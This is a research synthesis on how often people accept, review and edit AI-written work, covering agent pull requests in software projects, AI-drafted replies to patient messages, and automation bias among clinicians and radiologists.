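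A developer may have rewritten much of the agent's code before opening the pull request, and the project's records would not show this, so a single commit doesn't prove that the code was unchanged. The figure covers only revision after submission, whereas the ten-minute checks on Copilot's completions started as soon as the developer accepted them.

*Merged, Not Measured* describes nearly half of the merged requests as needing human revision, but these revisions were not necessarily all human corrections. In 41.1% of the revised requests, at least one later commit named Claude as a co-author. A developer may have spotted each problem and told Claude to fix it, or Claude may have been finishing its own work.

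Of the 214 revised agent-written requests, 47.7% included a bug fix, and the typical request gained changes almost as large as the original submission. Revised human-written requests grew by at least as much, so heavy revision seems to be a normal part of the process.

### Whether anyone reviewed the change

Merging is not always good evidence of quality, because code can be merged without a person examining it first. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests they took from AIDev. Human pull requests in those projects didn't get much attention either, so the lack of review may not reflect carelessness towards AI in particular.

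In projects with both kinds of request, 71% of the agent-written ones and 65% of the human-written ones received a review, but in many cases the only reviewer was another AI system. At least one person reviewed 30% of the agent-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. People's comments differed more clearly. About a quarter of their comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written requests.

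Other studies disagree about whether agents' code gets less scrutiny:

- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent requests and 30.5% of its human requests with no human review.
- In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, the review rate was typically 8.1 points lower for AI requests. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of agents may account for it.
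- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers with little ownership of a codebase got AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

The last result covers only code that people had started to discuss, so there may also be a large amount of code that nobody discussed. Open-source projects seem to review agents' code infrequently, about as often as they review human code.

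### A company that doubled its output

Private companies usually review more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where developers had AI coding tools with no spending limit. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

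Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That figure covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. The researchers' main estimate of AI's contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, because it compares each developer with their earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller requests.

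He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. Review changed far more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

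The company also had 3.1 times as many pull requests by the end of the study. For every 100 at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, of which about 99 had none. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number without one rose much more. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically. These could pass review without any human action, which removed the main obstacle to merging them.

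Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

### What flat merge and revert rates can hide

A merge rate depends on both the quality of the submissions and the strictness of the reviewers, so it can stay the same while both get worse. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes have a serious fault. Reviewers catch and reject eight, and merge the other 92. A year later, 20 of every 100 have a serious fault, and overworked reviewers again catch only eight. The merge rate is still 92%, but the merged changes now include 12 faulty ones instead of two.

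Reverts should expose some of those faults, but only if somebody notices them and undoes the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues therefore checked for patches too. In the week after an AI-labelled request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect a busy developer more than a faulty change.

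This is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse. Similarly, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged pull requests from agents were no more likely to introduce bugs than those from humans, and most differences were not statistically significant. It is harder to rule out slower damage, such as code that works but that nobody at the company understands well enough to change. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

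The flat rates are much weaker evidence about how carefully reviewers read the changes. The fall in written comments is more direct evidence and suggests that they looked less closely, although a reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Automated reviewers may also have caught problems that people used to point out. The company could separate these explanations by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers caught.

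### Why a share of AI-written code is not an acceptance rate

Google put the share of its code written by AI at 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic gave a figure of over 80% for May. Both figures are self-reported, and neither tells us how often engineers accept what AI writes. If A is the AI-written code that a company merges, H the human-written code that it merges, and P all the code that AI proposed, then:

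$$\text{AI share} = \frac{A}{A + H} \qquad \text{acceptance rate} = \frac{A}{P}$$

The AI share of merged code does not measure how much of the agents' code engineers accept. Suppose two teams each merge 800 lines from AI and 200 from people, so both have an AI share of 80%. If one team's agents proposed 1,000 lines and the other's proposed 8,000, the acceptance rates are 80% and 10%. The share can also rise with no change in the acceptance rate if people write less code themselves or ask agents to do more.

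At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the merge rate fell by six percentage points. Acceptance rates can't be worked out from Google's and Anthropic's figures because the companies don't publish how much AI-written code their engineers discard.

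## AI-drafted replies to patients: how often clinicians use them and how much they change

When a clinician answers a patient, the hospital's software can record the AI draft, whether the clinician started from it, and the message sent. Researchers can therefore count rejected drafts, whereas software companies leave out rejected suggestions when they publish the AI share of their code. Reported use rates range from 12% to 58%, and clinicians heavily rewrite many of the drafts they use.

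### From the patient's message to the draft

Most published figures come from a tool in the patient-records software of Epic, a large American vendor. In Groningen and at Stanford, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo first sorted each message into four categories: general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined instructions with the patient's message and chart data such as age and allergies. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote the draft.

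Hospitals differ in what information they give the model and what they allow in its drafts. Stanford included the patient's last clinic note. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ohio State pilot that left notes out because of privacy and cost. Groningen instructed the model not to give medical advice because of European rules on medical devices. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the drafts less useful, since patients often write to ask for medical advice.

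The clinician must then choose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. At Stanford and in a New York hospital system, clinicians could also skip this choice by using the reply button they had always used, so the default on those screens, if there was one, was to reply without AI.

At Stanford, a draft was available for 75% of the 12,844 replies clinicians sent during the study. The software skipped messages that weren't in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf, and it failed on another 5% for technical reasons.

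### What Groningen's clinicians kept

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians from 14 specialties. The clinicians began 529 replies from an AI draft, but only 227 of those replies kept enough of the draft's wording to meet the researchers' threshold. Those 227 replies contained a median of 86% of the draft's words.

The researchers set a threshold because clinicians might have opened some drafts by accident. Accidents are very unlikely to explain the other 302 openings. Some clinicians may have opened a draft to see whether it was usable, or to borrow its greeting. In the paper's example, the draft confirmed that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended sending a sample after that. The clinician's reply began with sympathy about the stomach flu, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the result was high.

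The software also timed each reply. These are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the reply began | Reading before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, mostly discarded | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, kept above the threshold | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started with a blank reply, but 19 seconds more reading. The four-second difference in total time could easily be chance (p = 0.69). Writing took longest when clinicians opened the draft and then discarded most of it. Very roughly, 227 kept drafts saved 14 seconds of writing each and 302 discarded ones added 12 seconds each, so the gains and losses about cancel out before counting the extra reading time.

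These comparisons don't show how a draft affects a given reply, because the clinicians chose which messages to use drafts for. They may have started from scratch when a short answer was enough. Clinicians who kept the draft took about as long but sent longer replies, with a median of 54 words compared with 34 for replies started from scratch.

Garcia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the same Stanford clinicians before and during the pilot. The average time per reply rose by 12 seconds, but the increase was not statistically significant. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and did not reply any faster.

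Clinicians may still prefer having a draft. At Stanford, their average rating of how demanding the inbox was fell from 61 to 47 on a 0–100 scale, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of this. But editing a draft could plausibly take less mental effort than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long.

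### Same prompts, different specialties

All of Groningen's specialties used the same prompts, but their use of the drafts varied greatly. The table omits five specialties with very few replies. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Specialty | Replies | Began from the draft | Share of those that kept it | Share of all replies that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% | 60% |
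| Orthopaedics | 27 | 100% | 41% | 41% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 95 | 93% | 43% | 40% |
| Dermatology | 37 | 68% | 48% | 32% |
| Nephrology | 68 | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 27% | 19% |
| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% | 11% |

"Kept" here means only that the reply passed the BLEU-1 threshold of 0.1. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues misleadingly label this column "majority of the draft text used", but a reply can pass with far less than half of its words matching the draft.

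Orthopaedic clinicians opened every draft and gastroenterologists opened 30%, but the gastroenterologists kept more of the drafts they opened. Gynaecologists opened most drafts and kept few. How often a specialty opens drafts is therefore a poor guide to how useful it finds them. Perhaps some clinicians open the draft routinely and then decide whether to keep it, while others read it first and open it only if it looks promising.

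Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the generic prompts suited some specialties' questions better than others. Individual habits could produce the same pattern, since the study averaged only about seven clinicians per specialty and one frequent user could shift the result. Use varied widely between clinicians at Stanford, where the average rate was 20% and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so many clinicians must have used almost no drafts while a few used a lot.

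### Use rates in other hospitals

Three other papers examine American deployments. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covers nine clinics in Colorado. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the New York system's logs. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers physicians at the University of Wisconsin and the nurses who later joined them.

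| Deployment | Users | Period | What the rate measures | Use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | 100 | March–June 2024 | 529 of 919 replies | 58% |
| Stanford | 162 | July–August 2023 | Replies with a draft, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| New York | 75 | October 2023–August 2024 | Cases in which the software showed a draft | 19.4% |
| Wisconsin, physicians | 27 | April–December 2023 | 1,327 of 7,605 drafts generated | 17.5% |
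| Wisconsin, with nurses | 44 | December 2023–February 2024 | 920 of 2,573 drafts generated | 35.8% |
| Colorado | 166 | September 2023–March 2024 | 2,596 of 21,323 drafts generated | 12% |

Ranking the hospitals by the last column would be a mistake, because many messages never get an answer. The New York software drafted a reply to every message, and 80% of those messages got no response. The New York rate of 19.4% comes from NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which does not make clear whether the rate includes unanswered messages. If it did, almost every reply would have begun from the draft, yet Mandal and colleagues call use low. The rate therefore almost certainly covers only answered messages, and it would be about 4% as a share of all drafts generated.

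Colorado's 12% is a share of all drafts generated, and English and colleagues don't say how many of the messages got a reply. If clinicians replied to half of the messages, they would have used the draft for 24% of their replies, a higher rate than New York's. The same uncertainty affects the Wisconsin figures.

Groningen's 58% is a share of replies, so this problem can't have lowered it. Its clinicians also had no third button to avoid the choice. That may have raised the rate, although Wisconsin's screen offered the same two options and its physicians used far fewer drafts. Groningen's clinicians had completed a course on the tool before they got access, so the least interested probably never entered the study.

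### Who uses the drafts

Nurses seem to like the drafts more than doctors do, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply faster with the tool, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that doctors get the more complex messages, which are harder for the model. Medical assistants were also unenthusiastic, possibly because drafts with clinical content went beyond what they are allowed to tell patients.

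At Stanford, gastroenterology nurses used 29% of their drafts on average, while the four nurses in primary care used 11%. Clinical pharmacists there had the highest rate, at 44%. A pilot with 323 participants across 13 outpatient specialties found an average use rate of 38%, with higher use among clinicians (43%) than among scheduling staff (33%). Job titles probably matter less than the messages each person receives. A pharmacist who mostly answers questions about medication may see the same kind of request many times a week, and a model is more likely to answer those correctly.

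If so, a hospital can raise its use rate by giving the tool to different people. Wisconsin's rate roughly doubled when 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians. The hospital also gave extra training at the same time, and the published total combines the two groups, so it isn't clear whether the physicians changed their behaviour.

### How much clinicians edit the drafts they use

Afshar and colleagues compared each draft with the final message using edit distance, which they converted into a similarity score from 0 to 1. They called a message "nearly identical" if it scored at least 0.975 and "similar" if it scored at least about 0.67. In a 400-character reply, the "nearly identical" threshold allows about ten characters of changes, enough to correct a dose.

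The paper groups unused drafts with heavily rewritten ones. The physicians used 1,327 drafts, and 704 messages were at least similar to their drafts, so about 623 drafts were used but mostly rewritten. This assumes that nobody who started from a blank reply wrote something very close to the draft.

| Final message compared with the draft | Drafts | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 18 | 1% |
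| Nearly identical | 184 | 14% |
| Similar | 502 | 38% |
| Different | 623 | 47% |

The "identical" and "nearly identical" rows together contain 202 drafts. Hu and colleagues list these as the 2.6% needing minimal or no editing, a share of all 7,605 drafts, including those that nobody used. They make up 15% of the drafts that physicians used.

Almost half of the drafts that Wisconsin's physicians used left little trace in the final wording. In Groningen, a similar proportion of opened drafts (57%) fell below the threshold, although the two measures aren't equivalent. Similarly, only five of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians in Colorado's survey agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

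### Do better prompts raise use?

If clinicians reject drafts because the drafts are poor, better prompts should raise the use rate. This appeared to happen in New York, where Mandal and colleagues report that use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the hospital refined its prompts.

Wisconsin tested a more elaborate method for choosing a prompt. Staff first wrote a prompt, and ChatGPT paraphrased it 20 times. The team kept the five versions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, and added examples of good replies. They then generated 25 drafts and chose the prompt whose drafts came closest to replies that experts considered ideal.

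Physicians gave a "thumbs down" to 12.0% of drafts before the change and 8.2% after it. But they also used fewer drafts, with use falling from 778 of 3,882 (20%) to 549 of 3,723 (15%). Hu and colleagues summarise this as no change in use, probably because a simple comparison in the paper found no significant difference. The main analysis, which adjusted for differences between physicians and in how many drafts each of them saw, found a significant decrease in use.

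Afshar and colleagues suggest that the physicians may already have formed opinions and habits that were slow to change, even when the drafts got better. This would fit the higher rate after nurses arrived, since the nurses had no earlier experience of worse drafts. But the fall in negative ratings may not show that the drafts improved. Physicians who have stopped paying attention to the drafts will neither use nor rate them, so use and negative ratings would both fall even if the drafts were just as bad.

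The New York staff had up to ten months to get used to the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of their learning from that of better prompts. The rise in Copilot's acceptance rate has the same problem. Hu and colleagues also describe a study by Yan and colleagues in which physicians became significantly more willing to send or edit drafts, instead of rejecting them, after several revisions of the prompt.

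A hospital could settle the question by randomly assigning each message to the old or the new prompt during the same weeks, so that clinicians' habits and experience would be the same for both. On the evidence so far, better prompts can probably help, but they don't reliably overcome a clinician's habits.

### Why clinicians discard drafts

In a study by Lee and colleagues, two primary care physicians judged 201 AI drafts against a standard framework for medical communication. GPT-3.5 had written the drafts in reply to real messages, after several rounds of improving the prompts. Only 26% had strengths and no flaws, 27% had flaws and no strengths, and the rest had both.

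The drafts were good at being polite and at describing common next steps. They were worst at giving information, where 89 drafts had a flaw and 43 had a strength. Most of these flawed drafts failed to address what the patient needed to know. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft gave information relevant to donating blood. Other drafts made wrong assumptions about how the clinic worked.

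Missing information explains some of these failures. The Ohio State model had no access to clinic notes. Colorado included the assessment and plan from the last note, which English and colleagues say made some drafts useful. When a patient reported that her hot flashes had subsided, one draft encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet from her last visit. But the model had no information about which kind of clinic it was writing for. It told a patient with a runny nose that the cause might be leaking cerebrospinal fluid, which might have been relevant in a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't in this one.

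Primary care physicians who rated drafts for *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* more often found the AI drafts unhelpful or irrelevant. The paper says this may be because of deliberate limits on medical information, which are meant to prevent invented facts and overreliance on the tool. Groningen's ban on medical advice would probably make drafts less helpful too.

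In New York, staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warmth, so using a single style for everyone will put off some users.

The two Ohio State reviewers also said they would use at least part of 56.5% of the drafts for general messages, averaged across the two of them, and 45.2% of those for clerical messages. They thought 45% of the usable general drafts needed major edits. These hypothetical use rates are much higher than the rates in most live deployments, probably because the reviewers had to read every draft, while a clinician with a full inbox may prefer to start typing without reading the draft.

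Two of the six physicians who tested the tool for Ohio State dropped out early, citing a lack of enthusiasm, and the other four all voted against adopting it. They said that existing features of the records software could do much the same job, and that checking and editing the drafts added to their mental load.

Disagreement between clinicians also limits use, because a draft that one doctor finds usable may not satisfy another. The two reviewers often disagreed about which drafts of general messages were usable. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.26 for these messages, compared with 0.81 for clerical messages.

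### What newer models might change

The live figures above date from April 2023 to August 2024. Hospitals have expanded their use of the technology since then. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement by the American Society of Nephrology, describes broad rollouts of Epic's drafting tool at many health systems. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of surveyed hospitals used some form of generative AI in 2024, though not necessarily for drafting replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers research up to September 2025, still reports low adoption in live pilots and edits to nearly every draft.

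Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) provide the best available indication of how newer models would do. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, they tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. They didn't observe clinicians editing the drafts.

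A language model trained for the purpose looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. The study combines them into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result among commercial models, 0.26, with a prompt that listed the typical elements of a good reply. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such a model would reduce clinicians' edits by about 26%.

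That conclusion is easy to misread because the reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply, not to starting from a blank box. Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. Precision is 0.20, recall is 0.40 and the score is about 0.27, close to Gemini's result. The clinician has to delete eight sentences and write three, which makes 11 edits. Deleting the whole draft and writing all five sentences would take 15, so 11 edits is a reduction of 27%. But a clinician who starts from a blank box makes only five edits, one for each sentence she writes. The draft saves her from writing two sentences, but she has to read ten and delete eight.

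Deleting is faster than writing, so this could still save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the study didn't measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors edited less than 30% of the text. Even the best drafts in the study needed far more editing than that.

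The 26% also comes from only 100 messages, which the researchers partly synthesised so they could release them publicly. On 300 real messages, the three smaller models that the team ran on its own servers did worse, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.14 depending on how the researchers adapted them.

Much of the mismatch arose because the drafts asked fewer questions and gave more answers than clinicians did. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models, without special adaptation, did so in 2% of their drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, whereas the physician asked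 whether she could be pregnant. Such a draft is hard to fix by editing because the clinician doesn't yet want to give an answer.

Better models may learn to ask more questions, and the researchers' training method raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%. Differences between clinicians will be harder to overcome. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24, so Gemini's drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply would have been. A low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad, and a model would have to learn each clinician's habits to score much higher.

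Real clinicians might also edit less than these estimates imply. The study assumes they want to send the reply they would have written without AI, but a clinician who reads a reasonable draft may keep sentences she would not have written herself.

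## Whether drafts change what clinicians tell patients and whether errors are caught

An AI draft may lead a clinician to send advice that she would not have given on her own. Hospital records can't show whether this happened, because they don't contain the reply she would have written without the draft. To address this, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, asked the same doctors to write replies both with and without a draft.

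### Six oncologists, with and without a draft

The study was a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages without a draft, as they would in their clinics. They then edited replies written by GPT-4 until they were fit to send, not knowing who or what had written them. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, the oncologists believed a human had written the draft in 31% of cases.

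The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Physicians who hadn't written any of the replies sorted the contents into ten categories. The mix of content in the edited replies differed clearly from that in the doctors' own replies, but not significantly from that in the drafts (p = 0.81). The doctors seem to have kept most of the draft text, although the p-value doesn't prove that the content was the same.

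Compared with the manual replies, GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse. They less often included advice to come in, whether urgently or not, or a description of what the doctor would do next.

In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more (0.6%) that it could cause death. Most of these drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. The doctors called the draft safe in 82.1% of ratings, so the share with any risk was higher than the share with severe risks. These figures include only the dangers the doctors noticed. The paper's main text doesn't report how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

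### Anchoring or a useful reminder

Chen and colleagues think the doctors may have adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using its text to express their own. They see signs of anchoring and automation bias in the similarity between drafts and edited replies. They also point out that doctors answering the same message agreed more on content when they edited drafts (kappa 0.52) than when they wrote replies manually (kappa 0.10).

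The drafts may have reminded the doctors of useful advice. For example, if a patient reports fatigue during radiotherapy, one doctor might write two sentences about a blood test and another might write two about gentle exercise. Their replies would have nothing in common, even though each doctor would agree with the other's advice. If both instead edited a long draft that covered blood tests and exercise, their replies would agree more without either doctor changing their mind. Mass General Brigham similarly suggests that doctors kept the drafts' educational content because they found it valuable.

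The instructions probably also made the edited replies more similar to the drafts. The doctors had to make each draft clinically acceptable, which is less demanding than making it say what they would have said. They also couldn't discard a draft and start again, which clinicians in the live pilots often did.

Advice that is in a doctor's manual reply but missing from her edited draft is better evidence of anchoring than advice that the draft adds. Suppose her manual reply to a breathless patient is "Please come to the clinic today", and the draft recommends rest and a call if the breathing gets worse. If her edited reply contains both, the draft has only added to what she wanted to say. If the instruction to come in is missing, she has left out something she considered necessary when she wrote alone, and being reminded of other advice can't explain that. The overall comparison combines all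 ten categories, so added education could account for much of the similarity even if the doctors restored every urgent instruction.

Clinicians probably change their assessments both because AI points out things they missed and because they trust it over their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI system's output. Their answers were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. These are self-reports, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

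### Longer replies in a real inbox

Tai-Seale and colleagues studied physicians at UC San Diego as they answered real patients. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 colleagues without drafts as a further comparison. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Reply time fell by 5.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

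The extra reading time may mean that physicians checked the drafts for errors, but median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31, in the group that got drafts immediately. A 100-word draft takes about 25 seconds to read at four words a second, so physicians must have skimmed many of the drafts or read them after starting the reply, when the software counted the time as writing. Some messages may also have had no draft.

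The increase in length may partly come from a disclosure. Replies that began from a draft included, by default, a sentence of roughly 90 characters explaining that software had generated part of the message. Typical replies before the pilot had 200 to 300 characters, and it's unclear from the paper whether its counts include the disclosure. Median length also rose unevenly, from 214 to 304 characters when the first group got drafts but only from 252 to 287 in the group that waited.

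Tai-Seale and colleagues publish three drafts with the replies that physicians sent. In one, the patient had asked about a dose of a drug that was causing weight loss:

| Subject | AI draft | Physician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday weekend, a billing problem, a trip to Thailand | Friendly remarks | The same remarks, word for word |
| The 1.75 mg dose | Offers a prescription but recommends an appointment first | Worries that the dose is fairly high and can't be split, and asks what the patient thinks |
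| Further lab tests | Promises to check the records | Reports having checked them, and thinks no tests are needed before the appointment |

The physician kept about two-thirds of the draft's wording but changed the medical answer. They also checked the records and deleted the draft's promise to do so.

This is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues fear, though three published examples are too few to tell how often it happens. Familiarity with the patient may partly explain the difference. The San Diego physician knew enough to question the dose, while the Boston oncologists were writing to invented patients. One San Diego participant reported using the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and the replies didn't need to be as personal. If that is common, drafts have the most influence on replies to unfamiliar patients, where doctors are least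 able to spot errors.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Researchers can test more directly whether clinicians follow bad output by giving them deliberately wrong answers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps determine what happens to the patient next. With each image, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

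| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases with misleading AI suggestions right. They averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

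The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists overstates the damage from wrong suggestions, because the baseline is their accuracy with correct suggestions, not their accuracy with none. For example, if these radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this would happen in a clinic.

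Two later studies did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less intensively at these images.

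The tool's false alarms did no such harm. Readers correctly judged the wrongly marked breasts to be healthy more often with the tool than without it (39% against 21%). Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about spots that would otherwise have worried them. On one normal mammogram with scores of 10% and 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the tool to two with it.

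*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms from the AI misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. They rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when reading without the AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63.3% both times. The study had only nine readers, so the difference between experience levels is based on very few people.

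### From a category to a drafted text

The percentages from these experiments don't apply to draft replies, because doctors can accept part of a draft. A radiologist also has the image on the screen, while a doctor may have to open the patient's chart to check a sentence. Errors in a draft therefore take more work to catch, although a doctor who knows the patient may spot them without looking anything up.

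The difficulty of noticing omissions probably does carry over to patient messages. A doctor can check each sentence of a draft against what she knows, but nothing in the draft prompts her to look for a missing instruction. In the Nottingham experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the tool had left unmarked. The equivalent in a patient message is a missing instruction to seek urgent care, which was the most common kind of dangerous flaw in the drafts in Chen and colleagues' study.

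Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when it comes as text. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, while the other group's had none. The physicians given flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though everyone in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

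In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A wrong draft by a trainee or colleague might therefore mislead a doctor about as much as a wrong AI draft.

### Errors left in radiology reports

Radiology reports are longer and more structured than patient messages, and radiologists often start them from existing text. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked three readers to report on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes editing an AI draft and sometimes a standard template. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the scans' original reports and add one to three errors in half of the cases.

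The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Roughly 15 of the 30 reports with a draft must have started with planted errors, for a total of 15 to 45. An independent radiologist found about eight significant errors in the 30 signed reports, so the readers probably removed many of the planted ones, unless most were too minor to count. The paper doesn't report how many planted errors remained in the signed reports.

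The AI draft is compared with a template that describes a normal chest. Template phrases such as "No pleural effusion" stay in the report unless the radiologist changes them. A radiologist who overlooks fluid around the lungs will therefore sign a false statement whether they start from the template or from a draft that also misses the fluid. An accurate draft can prevent that mistake by mentioning the fluid.

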